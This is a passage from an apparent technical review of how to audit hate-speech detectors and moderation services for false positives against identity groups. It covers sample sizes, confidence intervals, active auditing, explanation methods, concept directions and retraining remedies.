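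Auditors can also do without raters by using text from a source that rarely contains hate. Dixon and colleagues assumed that Wikipedia articles were non-toxic, and 99.5% of the passages in a sample they checked were. If the other 0.5% were wrongly labelled non-toxic, a false positive rate of 5% would be measured as only about 5.4%. But encyclopaedia articles seldom contain the first-person statements found in comments, such as "I am a gay man", and a detector trained on Wikipedia passages has an unfair advantage on them.

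In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) used tweets by members of the US House of Representatives, assuming that politicians would not tweet anything toxic. Of 84,502 tweets, 1,984 mentioned an identity, and Perspective labelled 10.3% of those as toxic. The flagged tweets included one commemorating victims of the Holocaust and one saying that Black girls lose the chance to learn when bias drives school discipline.

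This is good evidence of false positives even if some of the tweets are toxic. If Perspective catches 80% of toxic tweets, about 13% of these tweets would have to be toxic for all of its flags to be correct, which is hard to believe. The result is weaker evidence of bias, because Reichert and colleagues don't report how often Perspective flagged tweets that mention no identity, so readers can't tell whether the identity terms raised the rate or Perspective flagged political tweets in general. Comparing groups would also require checking the tweets about each one, since politicians may be more hostile to some groups than to others.

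## How many texts and queries an audit needs

Even if every reference label is correct, an audit tests only a sample of the texts a detector might receive, and another sample would give a somewhat different false positive rate. An auditor therefore has to estimate how far a measured rate may be from the true one, and how many texts it takes to detect a difference between two groups' rates.

### The margin of error for one rate

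Suppose a detector flags a share *p* of *n* harmless texts that the auditor drew at random. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If a detector flags 20 of 400 non-hateful texts, the measured false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% to 7.1%. If auditors repeated this many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many texts.

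This formula works badly when the detector flags few texts, which is common in audits of false positives. With one flag in 40 texts, it gives an interval from −2.3% to 7.3%, although a rate can't be negative. With no flags, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with 100 items and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That average covers true rates from 0 to 100%, and the formula does much worse at low ones. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, there is a 37% chance that it flags none of 100, and the interval then misses the true rate.

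Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

For one flag in 40 texts, it runs from 0.4% to 12.9%, so an audit that small says very little.

If a detector flags none of *n* harmless texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 300 texts, that limit is about 1%, because a detector with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of flagging none of them. A detector that flags none of HateCheck's 45 neutral and positive statements about a group could have a rate as high as about 6%, even if those statements were a random sample of what people write.

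### Comparing two groups

To find out whether the rates for two groups differ, an auditor needs about this many harmless texts about each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates, which the auditor has to guess or estimate from a small pilot study. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

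| True false positive rates | Harmless texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,100 |

In the first three rows, one group's rate is twice the other's, but the gap is much harder to detect when both rates are low. A detector with fewer false positives therefore needs a larger audit. Rates of around 5% are realistic. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a publicly available hate-speech classifier wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless comments in a test on about 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments.

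*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula. Auditors who draw texts before labelling them will get some hateful ones, which they can't use to measure false positives, and the formula allows for this. About 28% of the comments about gay people in Civil Comments are toxic, so getting 430 harmless ones takes about 600 comments. The formula also covers tests of whether a gap exceeds a tolerated size. If the tolerated gap is two percentage points, detecting the difference between 5% and 10% takes about 1,200 harmless texts per group instead of 430.

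Testing more texts about the group with the more variable results is slightly more efficient than an equal split. For rates of 5% and 10%, the best split is about 354 and 487 texts respectively, which saves only about 20 texts in total. But with fewer than about 280 harmless texts about the group with the 10% rate, no number of texts about the other group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

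Some published requirements are much higher. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that confirming a measured gap of five points in accuracy takes 11,903 examples, 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest test set for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. The calculation used a bound that doesn't rely on the normal approximation, and it assumed the maximum possible variance. With the variance implied by rates of 5% and 10%, the same bound would require fewer than 1,000 texts in total. Ethayarajh's conclusion that many bias test sets are too small still seems right for small gaps.

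### Rare groups, intersections and many comparisons

Even a huge dataset can contain too few texts about a particular group. In Civil Comments, only about 1,970 harmless comments are tagged as mentioning transgender people, and about 1,000 as mentioning heterosexual people. An auditor who used them all still couldn't reliably tell a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%. Collecting new comments is slow. If one comment in 500 mentions a group and 80% of those are harmless, an auditor has to go through about 270,000 comments to find 430 harmless ones. A keyword search is faster but misses some relevant comments.

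Intersections of groups, such as Black women or gay Muslims, are rarer than the groups themselves. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risks, the median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest intersection, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The number of possible intersections also grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations. According to *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024), even finding the disadvantaged combinations is believed to be computationally intractable in general.

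The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that a difference will appear by chance. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests of whether a language model's errors varied between groups of annotators. None met the corrected significance level of 0.05/21, or about 0.002. To detect a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, an auditor making 20 comparisons needs about 820 texts per group with the correction, up from 430 without it.

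A less strict method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which caps the expected share of false alarms among the groups the auditor reports. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to 26 simulated groups. Another, from Cherian and Candès's *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), repeatedly resamples the test data to calculate limits that hold for all groups at once. An auditor can use these limits to identify groups with unacceptable false positive rates and to certify that other groups' rates are acceptable.

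Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common measures that combine all the gaps into a single number exaggerate differences between groups, because random errors make equal rates look unequal. This also affects the false positive equality difference, the sum that Dixon and colleagues used. Suppose a detector wrongly flags exactly 5% of harmless texts for each of 50 identity terms. The expected sum is about 0.85 instead of zero with 100 independent texts per term, and still about 0.27 with 1,000.

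To correct for sampling error, Lum and colleagues subtract the variance it would produce from the measured variance between groups. Their confidence intervals need a second correction because resampling adds more random error. In simulations with 100 equally treated groups of 50 people, uncorrected intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections contained it 99.7% of the time.

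### Near-copies and inconsistent answers

Sentences made from the same template tend to get the same result, so each one adds less information than a separate text would. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with maths problems. Between repeated draws, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the test used 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it used ten variants of each of ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time.

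The standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74. If hate-speech templates had the same correlation, 430 sentences from 43 templates would give about as much information as 56 independent texts. Adding more identity terms or names to those templates could not raise that number above about 58. The 0.74 estimate may not hold for hate speech, but an auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot study. Writing new templates is more useful than adding variants to existing ones.

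Comparing groups on the same templates partly makes up for this, because a difficult template is difficult whichever group it names. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 10%, and whenever the detector flags a template for the first group, it also flags it for the second. About 150 different templates would then be enough to detect the gap, compared with 430 separate texts per group. If the flags for the two groups were unrelated, pairing the sentences would not reduce the number needed.

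Prompted language models can also give different answers to the same query. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three language models each categorized German survey responses twice, using the setting that should remove randomness, and only one gave identical answers both times. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that hate-speech classifications were highly but not perfectly consistent across three identical runs.

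Randomness in the model's answers doesn't increase the number of texts needed to estimate a false positive rate if the auditor sends each text once, because the formulas above already treat each answer as partly random. It matters more for identity swaps. If a model flags a borderline sentence 30% of the time whichever group it names, two versions of the sentence will get different verdicts in 42% of comparisons. To attribute a difference to the identity term, an auditor has to send each version several times. Repeating queries reduces only the randomness in the model's answers, so it doesn't replace testing more sentences.

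### Choosing the next query

In active auditing, the auditor chooses each query based on the answers so far. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) presents methods with mathematical guarantees for estimating demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of cases that a model flags. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate this difference to within ε.

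Yan and Zhang's approach assumes that the auditor knows which family of models the detector belongs to, such as all linear classifiers. Each answer rules out the members of the family that would have answered differently. The auditor finds the largest and smallest differences among the remaining members, then picks the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case. Once the largest and smallest differences are within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of the true difference. Finding the best query exactly is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also provide an approximate method.

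Unlike random sampling, the approach also guarantees that the estimate can't become badly wrong if a provider changes its model after the audit but keeps the same answers to the audited queries. This is because every model in the family that gives those answers has a similar difference.

These advantages shrink as models become more flexible. Yan and Zhang show that for some rich families of models, random sampling is close to the best way to estimate the difference. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a family can fit any set of answers, no choice of queries protects against later changes better than random sampling. Modern language models are very flexible, so the guarantees probably offer little for the detectors auditors now face.

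Demographic parity is also the wrong target for this audit, because it counts correct flags along with false positives. An auditor could fix that by using only texts labelled harmless, where any difference in flag rates is a difference in false positive rates, but would then need reference labels, which demographic parity does not require. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, extend active auditing to more than two groups and answer a theoretical question that Yan and Zhang left open, but they too measure differences in all flags, correct or not.

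### BAFA

In January 2026, Hartmann and colleagues published BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which adapts this approach to language models. It estimates the difference in within-group AUC between two groups. In the hate-speech experiment, it worked as follows:

1. The auditor starts with a pool of about 50,000 comments that already have toxicity labels and group tags, and queries the detector on one comment from each combination of group and label.
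2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce the detector's scores on the queried comments to within 0.01. One is trained to make the AUC difference across the pool as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. The two differences form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate.
4. The auditor compares the two models' scores on the remaining comments and queries the detector on the 16 where they disagree most. An adjustment keeps the mix of groups and labels close to that of the pool.
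5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 until the interval is narrow enough.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a detector they hosted themselves and had deliberately biased by flipping training labels, mostly for texts about Black people. This produced an AUC difference of about 0.14 between comments about white and Black people. Over 20 runs, BAFA's average error first fell below 0.02 after 144 queries. Stratified sampling, which draws comments at random in proportion to each group's share of the pool, took 5,956 queries.

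The 41-fold saving is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. At the lower end, the saving would be about ninefold. With a less demanding target of 0.05, BAFA needed 80 queries and stratified sampling needed 452. BAFA's figure of 144 also depends on knowing the true difference. A real auditor wouldn't know it and would have to stop when the interval was narrow enough, but the experiments didn't use that rule.

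The interval contained the true difference more than 95% of the time for the biased detector. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and the interval contained the true difference between men and women only 33–37% of the time. The misses were usually small, averaging about 0.01. BAFA needed 340 queries to reach an error of 0.02, compared with 1,748 for stratified sampling, but the true difference was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of that size could hide much of it.

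The choice of target is a more serious limitation for an audit of false positives, because a difference in within-group AUC can miss a uniform shift in one group's scores. Hartmann and colleagues mention estimating differences in false positive rates at a fixed threshold as a possible extension, but they do not test it.

BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the labelling, because the whole pool needs labels and group tags before the audit starts. An auditor with such a pool could compare false positive rates of 5% and 10% without BAFA, using about 860 randomly chosen harmless comments. For a single comparison, the saving may therefore not justify BAFA's four to six hours of computing on a graphics processor. Queries are also often affordable. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), a study of false positives in several language models, reports about $500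 in fees for GPT and Claude models. Fewer queries would help with repeated audits, strict rate limits, or many groups and languages. The 2025 audit of commercial services, for example, used about five million queries.

### Saving labels instead

If labels cost more than queries, the auditor can query the detector first and then label only a sample of the texts. Suppose the auditor sends 10,000 unlabelled texts about a group, of which 8,000 are harmless, to a detector that flags 1% of harmless texts and 80% of hateful ones. The detector flags 1,680 texts, 80 of them wrongly. The auditor then labels random samples of 300 flagged and 300 unflagged texts, and uses the share of harmless texts in each sample to estimate the false positive rate. These 600 labels give about the same precision as 1,800 labels on texts chosen without regard to the detector's output.

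Other methods combine a small number of human labels with cheaper data, such as unlabelled cases or a language model's labels. The simulations in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) use 1,000 labelled cases and 20,000 unlabelled ones. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model labels every text and people check some of them to correct the model's errors. The method's confidence intervals remain valid if the auditor looks at the results along the way and stops once they are precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, so an auditor who uses them should fix the number of texts in advance.

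## What explanations and access to internals add

With enough texts and reliable labels, an auditor can show, for example, that a detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about gay people and 3% of other harmless comments. These rates don't reveal the cause. The detector may react to the word "gay", or to words that often appear near it, such as "homophobia". Or it may treat all groups alike but make more mistakes on comments about gay people because more of them quote insults. Each cause needs a different fix. Researchers look for the cause with explanation methods, some of which need only queries to the detector, while others need access to its internals.

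### Attribution by queries alone

Token attribution estimates how much each word contributed to a detector's score. In the simplest method, occlusion, the auditor removes one word, sends the text again and records the change in score. The result depends on which other words are present, so many auditors use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score when that word is added to the text, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added.

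The scores below are invented. They are for a short sentence in which the auditor masks "gay", "proud", both or neither.

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "gay" only | 0.60 |
| "proud" only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Unmasking "gay" first raises the score by 0.55 (from 0.05 to 0.60), and unmasking it after "proud" raises the score by 0.35. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.45. Unmasking "proud" first changes nothing, and unmasking it after "gay" lowers the score by 0.20, so its Shapley value is −0.10. The two values add up to 0.35, the difference between the scores of the full sentence and the sentence with both words masked. Occlusion would give +0.35 and −0.20, which add up to only 0.15.

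For a text with *n* words, the value of word *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(S with *i*) − *f*(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other words, and *f* is the score with only those words visible. A two-word text takes four queries, a ten-word text takes 1,024 and a twenty-word text takes more than a million. Auditors therefore sample the combinations, but even a sample takes many queries. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) used about 100 altered texts per word, although the same altered text could be used for several words.

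Masked sentences can also mislead. Deleting two words from "I am a gay man" may leave "I a gay", and the detector's score may reflect the fragment's oddness more than the missing words. Some models have a special mask symbol, but to use it the auditor has to know which model the detector uses, and the symbol may not have appeared in the data that trained the detector to recognise hate. BERT can fill the gap instead, but it predicts the original word about half the time, which makes predictable words look unimportant. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a detector built on readable adjectives such as "hostile" and "sexist", notes that word-level explanations often highlight questionable words, such as "is" or "you".

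### Comparing explanations with measured errors

Balkır and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by using a language model they had trained only on harmless text to fill the gaps. They scored each word on necessity, which measures how often the verdict changes when the word is replaced, and sufficiency, which measures how often the verdict stays the same when the word remains and others change. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

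The researchers trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using labels for either hate or abuse in general. They generated explanations for the classifiers' correct predictions on openly hateful HateCheck sentences, then compared these explanations with the false positive rates on HateCheck's 45 neutral and positive statements about each group. The table gives the results for "Muslims". LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple model to the detector's scores on altered versions of a text.

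| Training data and labels | Sufficiency | Shapley value | LIME score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| First dataset, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Second dataset, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Second dataset, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Third dataset, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Third dataset, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

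Sufficiency followed the false positive rate fairly closely. The Shapley values were nearly the same for two classifiers with rates of 78% and 22%, and one classifier with a rate of 78% had a LIME score just below zero. The Shapley values may still be correct, since they divide credit among all the words in a hateful sentence. An identity term can get a small share even if it would trigger a flag by itself.

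None of this measures the error better than 45 direct queries per classifier, which Balkır and colleagues used to get the rates in the last column. The explanations are more useful for telling different errors apart. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both groups' terms wrongly flagged 72% of abuse aimed at individuals and 37% of abuse aimed at objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." It gave too little weight to who or what the target was. The classifier with the highest necessity flagged at most 2% of either kind of abuse, but it still flagged 82% of the harmless statements about Muslims.

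### Gradients and attention

An auditor with access to internals can replace many of these queries by calculating the gradient of the score once, with respect to the numbers that represent each word. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual text. Other methods use attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each word when it processes the others, but a word with a large attention weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the score.

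*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares Shapley values and integrated gradients on a toxicity classifier, notes that few studies have compared explanation methods on false positives and false negatives. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison here, tested 16 variants of explanation methods on BERT-type classifiers and prompted language models, using comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion without slurs. For each comment, the researchers measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed when they swapped the group. They then checked whether the explanations gave identity terms more weight in the comments where confidence changed most.

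Several methods did well at this. Occlusion was best for BERT, although it needs only queries, while gradient methods were best for Qwen3-4B, a prompted language model. Among 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts on comments about race, the half in which the gradients gave identity terms the most weight had an average swap effect of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the other half.

Language models were much worse at spotting biased verdicts. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 verdicts as biased, and swaps had less effect on those than on the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, and swaps had an average effect of 4.4 points on those, compared with 2.4 on the rest. This is another reason to be cautious about the explanations that Wang and Song collected from their four models.

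Explanations were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. None consistently did as well as running the swap test on a few hundred comments, which usually takes fewer resources. For differences between groups in accuracy and error rates, neither explanations nor direct measurements on those few hundred comments ranked the models better than chance. This is unsurprising because detecting a gap in false positives takes many more texts, and explanations don't appear to solve this problem.

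### Concept directions

Gradients and attention give results for individual words, but a detector may also respond to something more general, such as negative sentiment. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, studied this in a public toxicity detector. Its developer had trained it on Civil Comments to do well on AUC-based measures of bias as well as overall AUC. The method had four steps:

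1. They filled the template "They are [adjective]" with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.
2. For each level, they averaged the detector's activations over 50 randomly chosen sentences. The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations that stands for the concept.
3. For each of 1,000 random tweets, they calculated S(*x*) = ∇*h*(*r<sub>x</sub>*) · *v*. Here *r<sub>x</sub>* is the tweet's activation and *h* turns activations into a score. If S is positive, moving the activation slightly towards the concept raises the score.
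4. The concept score is the share of tweets for which S is positive. They repeated the calculation with 100 different averages.

For the toxicity label, the concept score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and zero for the rest, a pattern that a sensible detector should produce. The pattern did not hold when identity terms replaced "They". For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the concept score stayed high even for positive adjectives, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a text would tend to raise its toxicity score. For disabled people, the detector was insensitive even to very negative adjectives, which suggests that it may miss abuse aimed at them.

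This is good evidence that a detector can do well on summary measures of bias and still react to identity terms. It is weaker evidence that finding the problem requires access to internals, because the researchers also ran a test that anyone with query access could run. They added the "They are" sentences to random tweets and compared the scores before and after. Very negative adjectives raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, negative ones by 0.12, and the others by 0.01 or less.

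One argument for concept scores is that they add information to the output probabilities. A mixture of very negative and very positive adjectives raised the probability by 0.11, almost as much as negative adjectives did, but had a concept score of only 0.01. However, an auditor without access to the model's internals would also have seen the difference by testing the two kinds of adjective separately.

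Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) later compared the two approaches directly in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*. They ran three detectors on 140 hateful HateCheck sentences, such as "[identity] are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones, such as "You have to stop calling [identity] disgusting." They then averaged each detector's accuracy over all thresholds. A detector that couldn't tell the two kinds of sentence apart would score 0.50. The three detectors scored 0.60, 0.59 and 0.50.

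The researchers then measured how strongly each detector responded to the concept of describing a protected group with negative emotion words. The third detector stood out on this measure too, scoring 0.15 against 0.04 and 0.05 for the others. The researchers prefer the concept method because it doesn't require a labelled test set. But they warn that its scores are only suitable for comparing detectors, and that a detector may have problems the method doesn't find. The method therefore can't replace a false positive rate, which has a clear meaning for a single detector.

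### Retraining with a penalty

Developers can also use explanations to change a detector. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts, then tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles containing 25 group words such as "muslim" and "black". They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so nearly every flag would be a false positive.

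They measured a word's importance, φ(*w*), by masking it and recording the average change in score while a language model varied the words around it. They then trained the classifier to minimise

L = L′ + α Σ<sub>w</sub> φ(*w*)²

L′ is the ordinary training loss, the sum is over the group words in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training this way requires gradients, because the developer must know how each weight affects φ. The obvious alternative was to delete the group words from both the training and test texts. The table gives averages over ten runs.

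| Method | Hateful Gab posts caught | F1 on Gab posts | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.8% | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Group words deleted | 60.1% | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 9.9% |

F1 combines the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught with the share of its flags that were correct. The strong penalty reduced false positives about as much as deletion did, but the classifier caught more hate than it did after deletion. The benefit depends on the training data. A classifier trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, initially flagged only 7.7% of the articles wrongly. The strong penalty reduced this to 4.6%, while deletion reduced it only to 7.5%.

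### Stand-in words

Kennedy and colleagues deleted the group words from both the training and test texts, so the classifier never processed them. A real detector has to handle comments that contain these words, and deleting them only from the training data works much less well.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, removed every mention of 50 identity terms from the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to recognise toxic comments. Removing the terms reduced false positives somewhat, but the differences between terms hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the differences before and after the removal. When the researchers started from a model with random weights, which had not already learned from large amounts of text, the correlation was only 0.09.

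Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, tested whether other words in the training comments were acting as stand-ins for the missing terms. They looked for words that appeared with an identity term more often than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ] ÷ −log *p*(*x*, *y*)

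Here *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each word occurs, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often they occur together. The measure is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always occur together. If one word appears in 1% of comments, another in 0.5% and both in 0.1%, the measure is about 0.43. The words most closely associated with "gay" included "homophobia", "lesbian" and "sexuality", along with several insults.

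The researchers masked different words in the training comments, trained BERT on each version, and tested each model on 89,000 template sentences and on real comments held back from training.

| Words masked in training | False positive rate, templates | False positive rate, real comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31% | 3.55% |
| A random 30% of words | 7.72% | 4.87% |
| Identity terms | 7.69% | 3.44% |
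| Identity terms and stand-in words | 1.81% | 1.69% |

These rates are averages across identity terms. Without masking, BERT flagged nearly every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual", and masking only the identity terms didn't change this. Masking the stand-in words as well reduced the rate for "homosexual" to about 30%. For "gay", the paper gives two different figures, 18% and 38%.

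Stand-in words can affect a test sentence's score without appearing in it. BERT had already learned from other text that "gay" and words such as "homophobia" occur in similar contexts, so when it learned to treat the associated words as signs of toxicity, it probably began to treat "gay" as one too. Steed and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the models already associated "gay" with abuse before they were trained on the Wikipedia comments. Both explanations may be partly right. The large improvement from masking stand-in words suggests that the Wikipedia comments played a major part, but some of the masked words were insults, which are real signs of toxicity. On real comments that mentioned identity terms, false positives halved but average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the repaired model probably missed more toxic comments.

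A developer's statement that it removed identity terms from its training data is therefore poor evidence that the problem is gone. An auditor can check by querying the detector, and should include harmless texts with likely stand-ins for those terms, such as "mosque" or "homophobia", because a test limited to identity terms would miss false positives on comments that contain only the stand-ins.

### The case against query-only audits

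Casper and colleagues argue that access to internals and development records allows much closer scrutiny than queries alone. Several of their arguments apply to hate-speech detectors.

An auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the texts that people might write, and has to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, these tests can't guarantee anything about the rest. The results also depend on the auditor's choices. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its decision process is biased, as with the detector that Nejadgholi and colleagues studied in 2022. A developer who knows the test can also change the system's answers to the test sentences without changing anything else.

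Queries don't let an auditor examine a system's components separately. If a moderation service combines a word filter with a language model, the auditor may not be able to tell which one flagged "I am a gay man." Explanations based on queries are often unreliable. They can fail to identify which parts of a text caused a decision, and a developer can design a system so that these explanations are misleading.

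Casper and colleagues also argue that internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against such adaptation than any number of sample conversations.

These arguments are strong against using queries to certify that a detector has no bias, but much weaker against using them to measure its false positive rate on a specified set of texts. That rate depends only on inputs, outputs and labels, and the paper itself lists test sets among the techniques that auditors can use with query access.

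The objection that there are too many possible inputs to test is most serious for rare failures, such as a strange phrase that makes a model behave dangerously. A false positive rate is an average, so an auditor can estimate it from a random sample of a website's comments, with a known margin of error. The auditor's choice of texts affects the result, but an engineer inside the company also has to choose texts. Keeping the test sentences secret, or drawing new ones for each audit, makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them.

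Even the argument about activations has limits here, because a detector that couldn't distinguish between groups could still flag harmless sentences about all of them, as Garg and colleagues' placeholder model did. Access to internals also doesn't yet provide the guarantees that queries lack. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody has scaled thorough analysis of a network's computations to large models.

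### Finding new terms, tracing causes and checking repairs

Access to internals is more valuable when the auditor doesn't know what to test. Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's importance over their test posts and listed the 20 words that contributed most to a hate classification. Besides slurs, the list included "mosques", "islam" and "mexican", as well as "nitrous", "niro" and "nihon" (a name for Japan). The last three start with the same two letters as a racial slur on the list, and BERT may have processed them similarly because it breaks unfamiliar words into fragments. Few auditors would think to test "nitrous", but an outsider who gets scores could produce a similar list by masking words in many real comments. With gradients, the search would take much less computation.

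The same analysis can reveal side effects of a repair. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking, while "infection" rose 2,556 places and entered the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues treat such changes as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context of hateful posts. That may be right, but the classifier could also now be more likely to flag harmless posts about illness, and querying it with such posts would show whether it is.

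Development records are often more useful than weights for tracing causes. Panda and colleagues found the stand-in words by counting words in the training comments. Steed and colleagues compared two possible sources of false positives across identity terms. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions in the training comments was associated with a 6.3% increase in a term's false positive rate, compared with only a 3.7% increase for a large rise in the original language model's negative associations with the term. These are correlations, and changing the word counts did not reliably remove the bias, but the results suggest looking at the training comments first.

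An auditor can use queries to measure whether a repair reduced the false positive rate on new texts. It usually takes more access to find out how the repair was made, for example whether the developer retrained the model on better data or only added a filter that lets certain phrases through. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors the data used for a repair and the model's weights from before and after the repair.

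Explanations can be misleading if the developer used the same explanation method to repair the detector. Wang and colleagues trained BERT with penalties on identity terms, as Kennedy and colleagues had done, but with several explanation methods. After a penalty on attention, attention weights became much worse for identifying which verdicts depended on the group, though occlusion still worked well. A developer who reports low attention weights on "gay" in a repaired detector may therefore have changed the weights without removing the bias. The auditor should use a different explanation method from the one used in the repair, and measure the false positive rate again.

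Developers often object that such access could expose trade secrets or allow someone to copy the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without downloading the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Most of the methods above would work under either arrangement, since they need only the results of calculations on the weights.

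## Audits of commercial moderation services

Anyone can query the moderation services that technology companies offer to customers, so researchers can audit them without the provider's help. Several teams have published such audits since 2024. They agree that the services make more mistakes on text about some groups than on other text, but they disagree about which services are worst. Google's service looked fairest in one audit and had the highest false positive rates in another. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a platform, Twitch, moderates in practice.

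### Error rates for five services

For their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries between March and August 2024 to OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the moderation function of Google's Natural Language service. They ran the first two of their three experiments twice that year and got consistent results.

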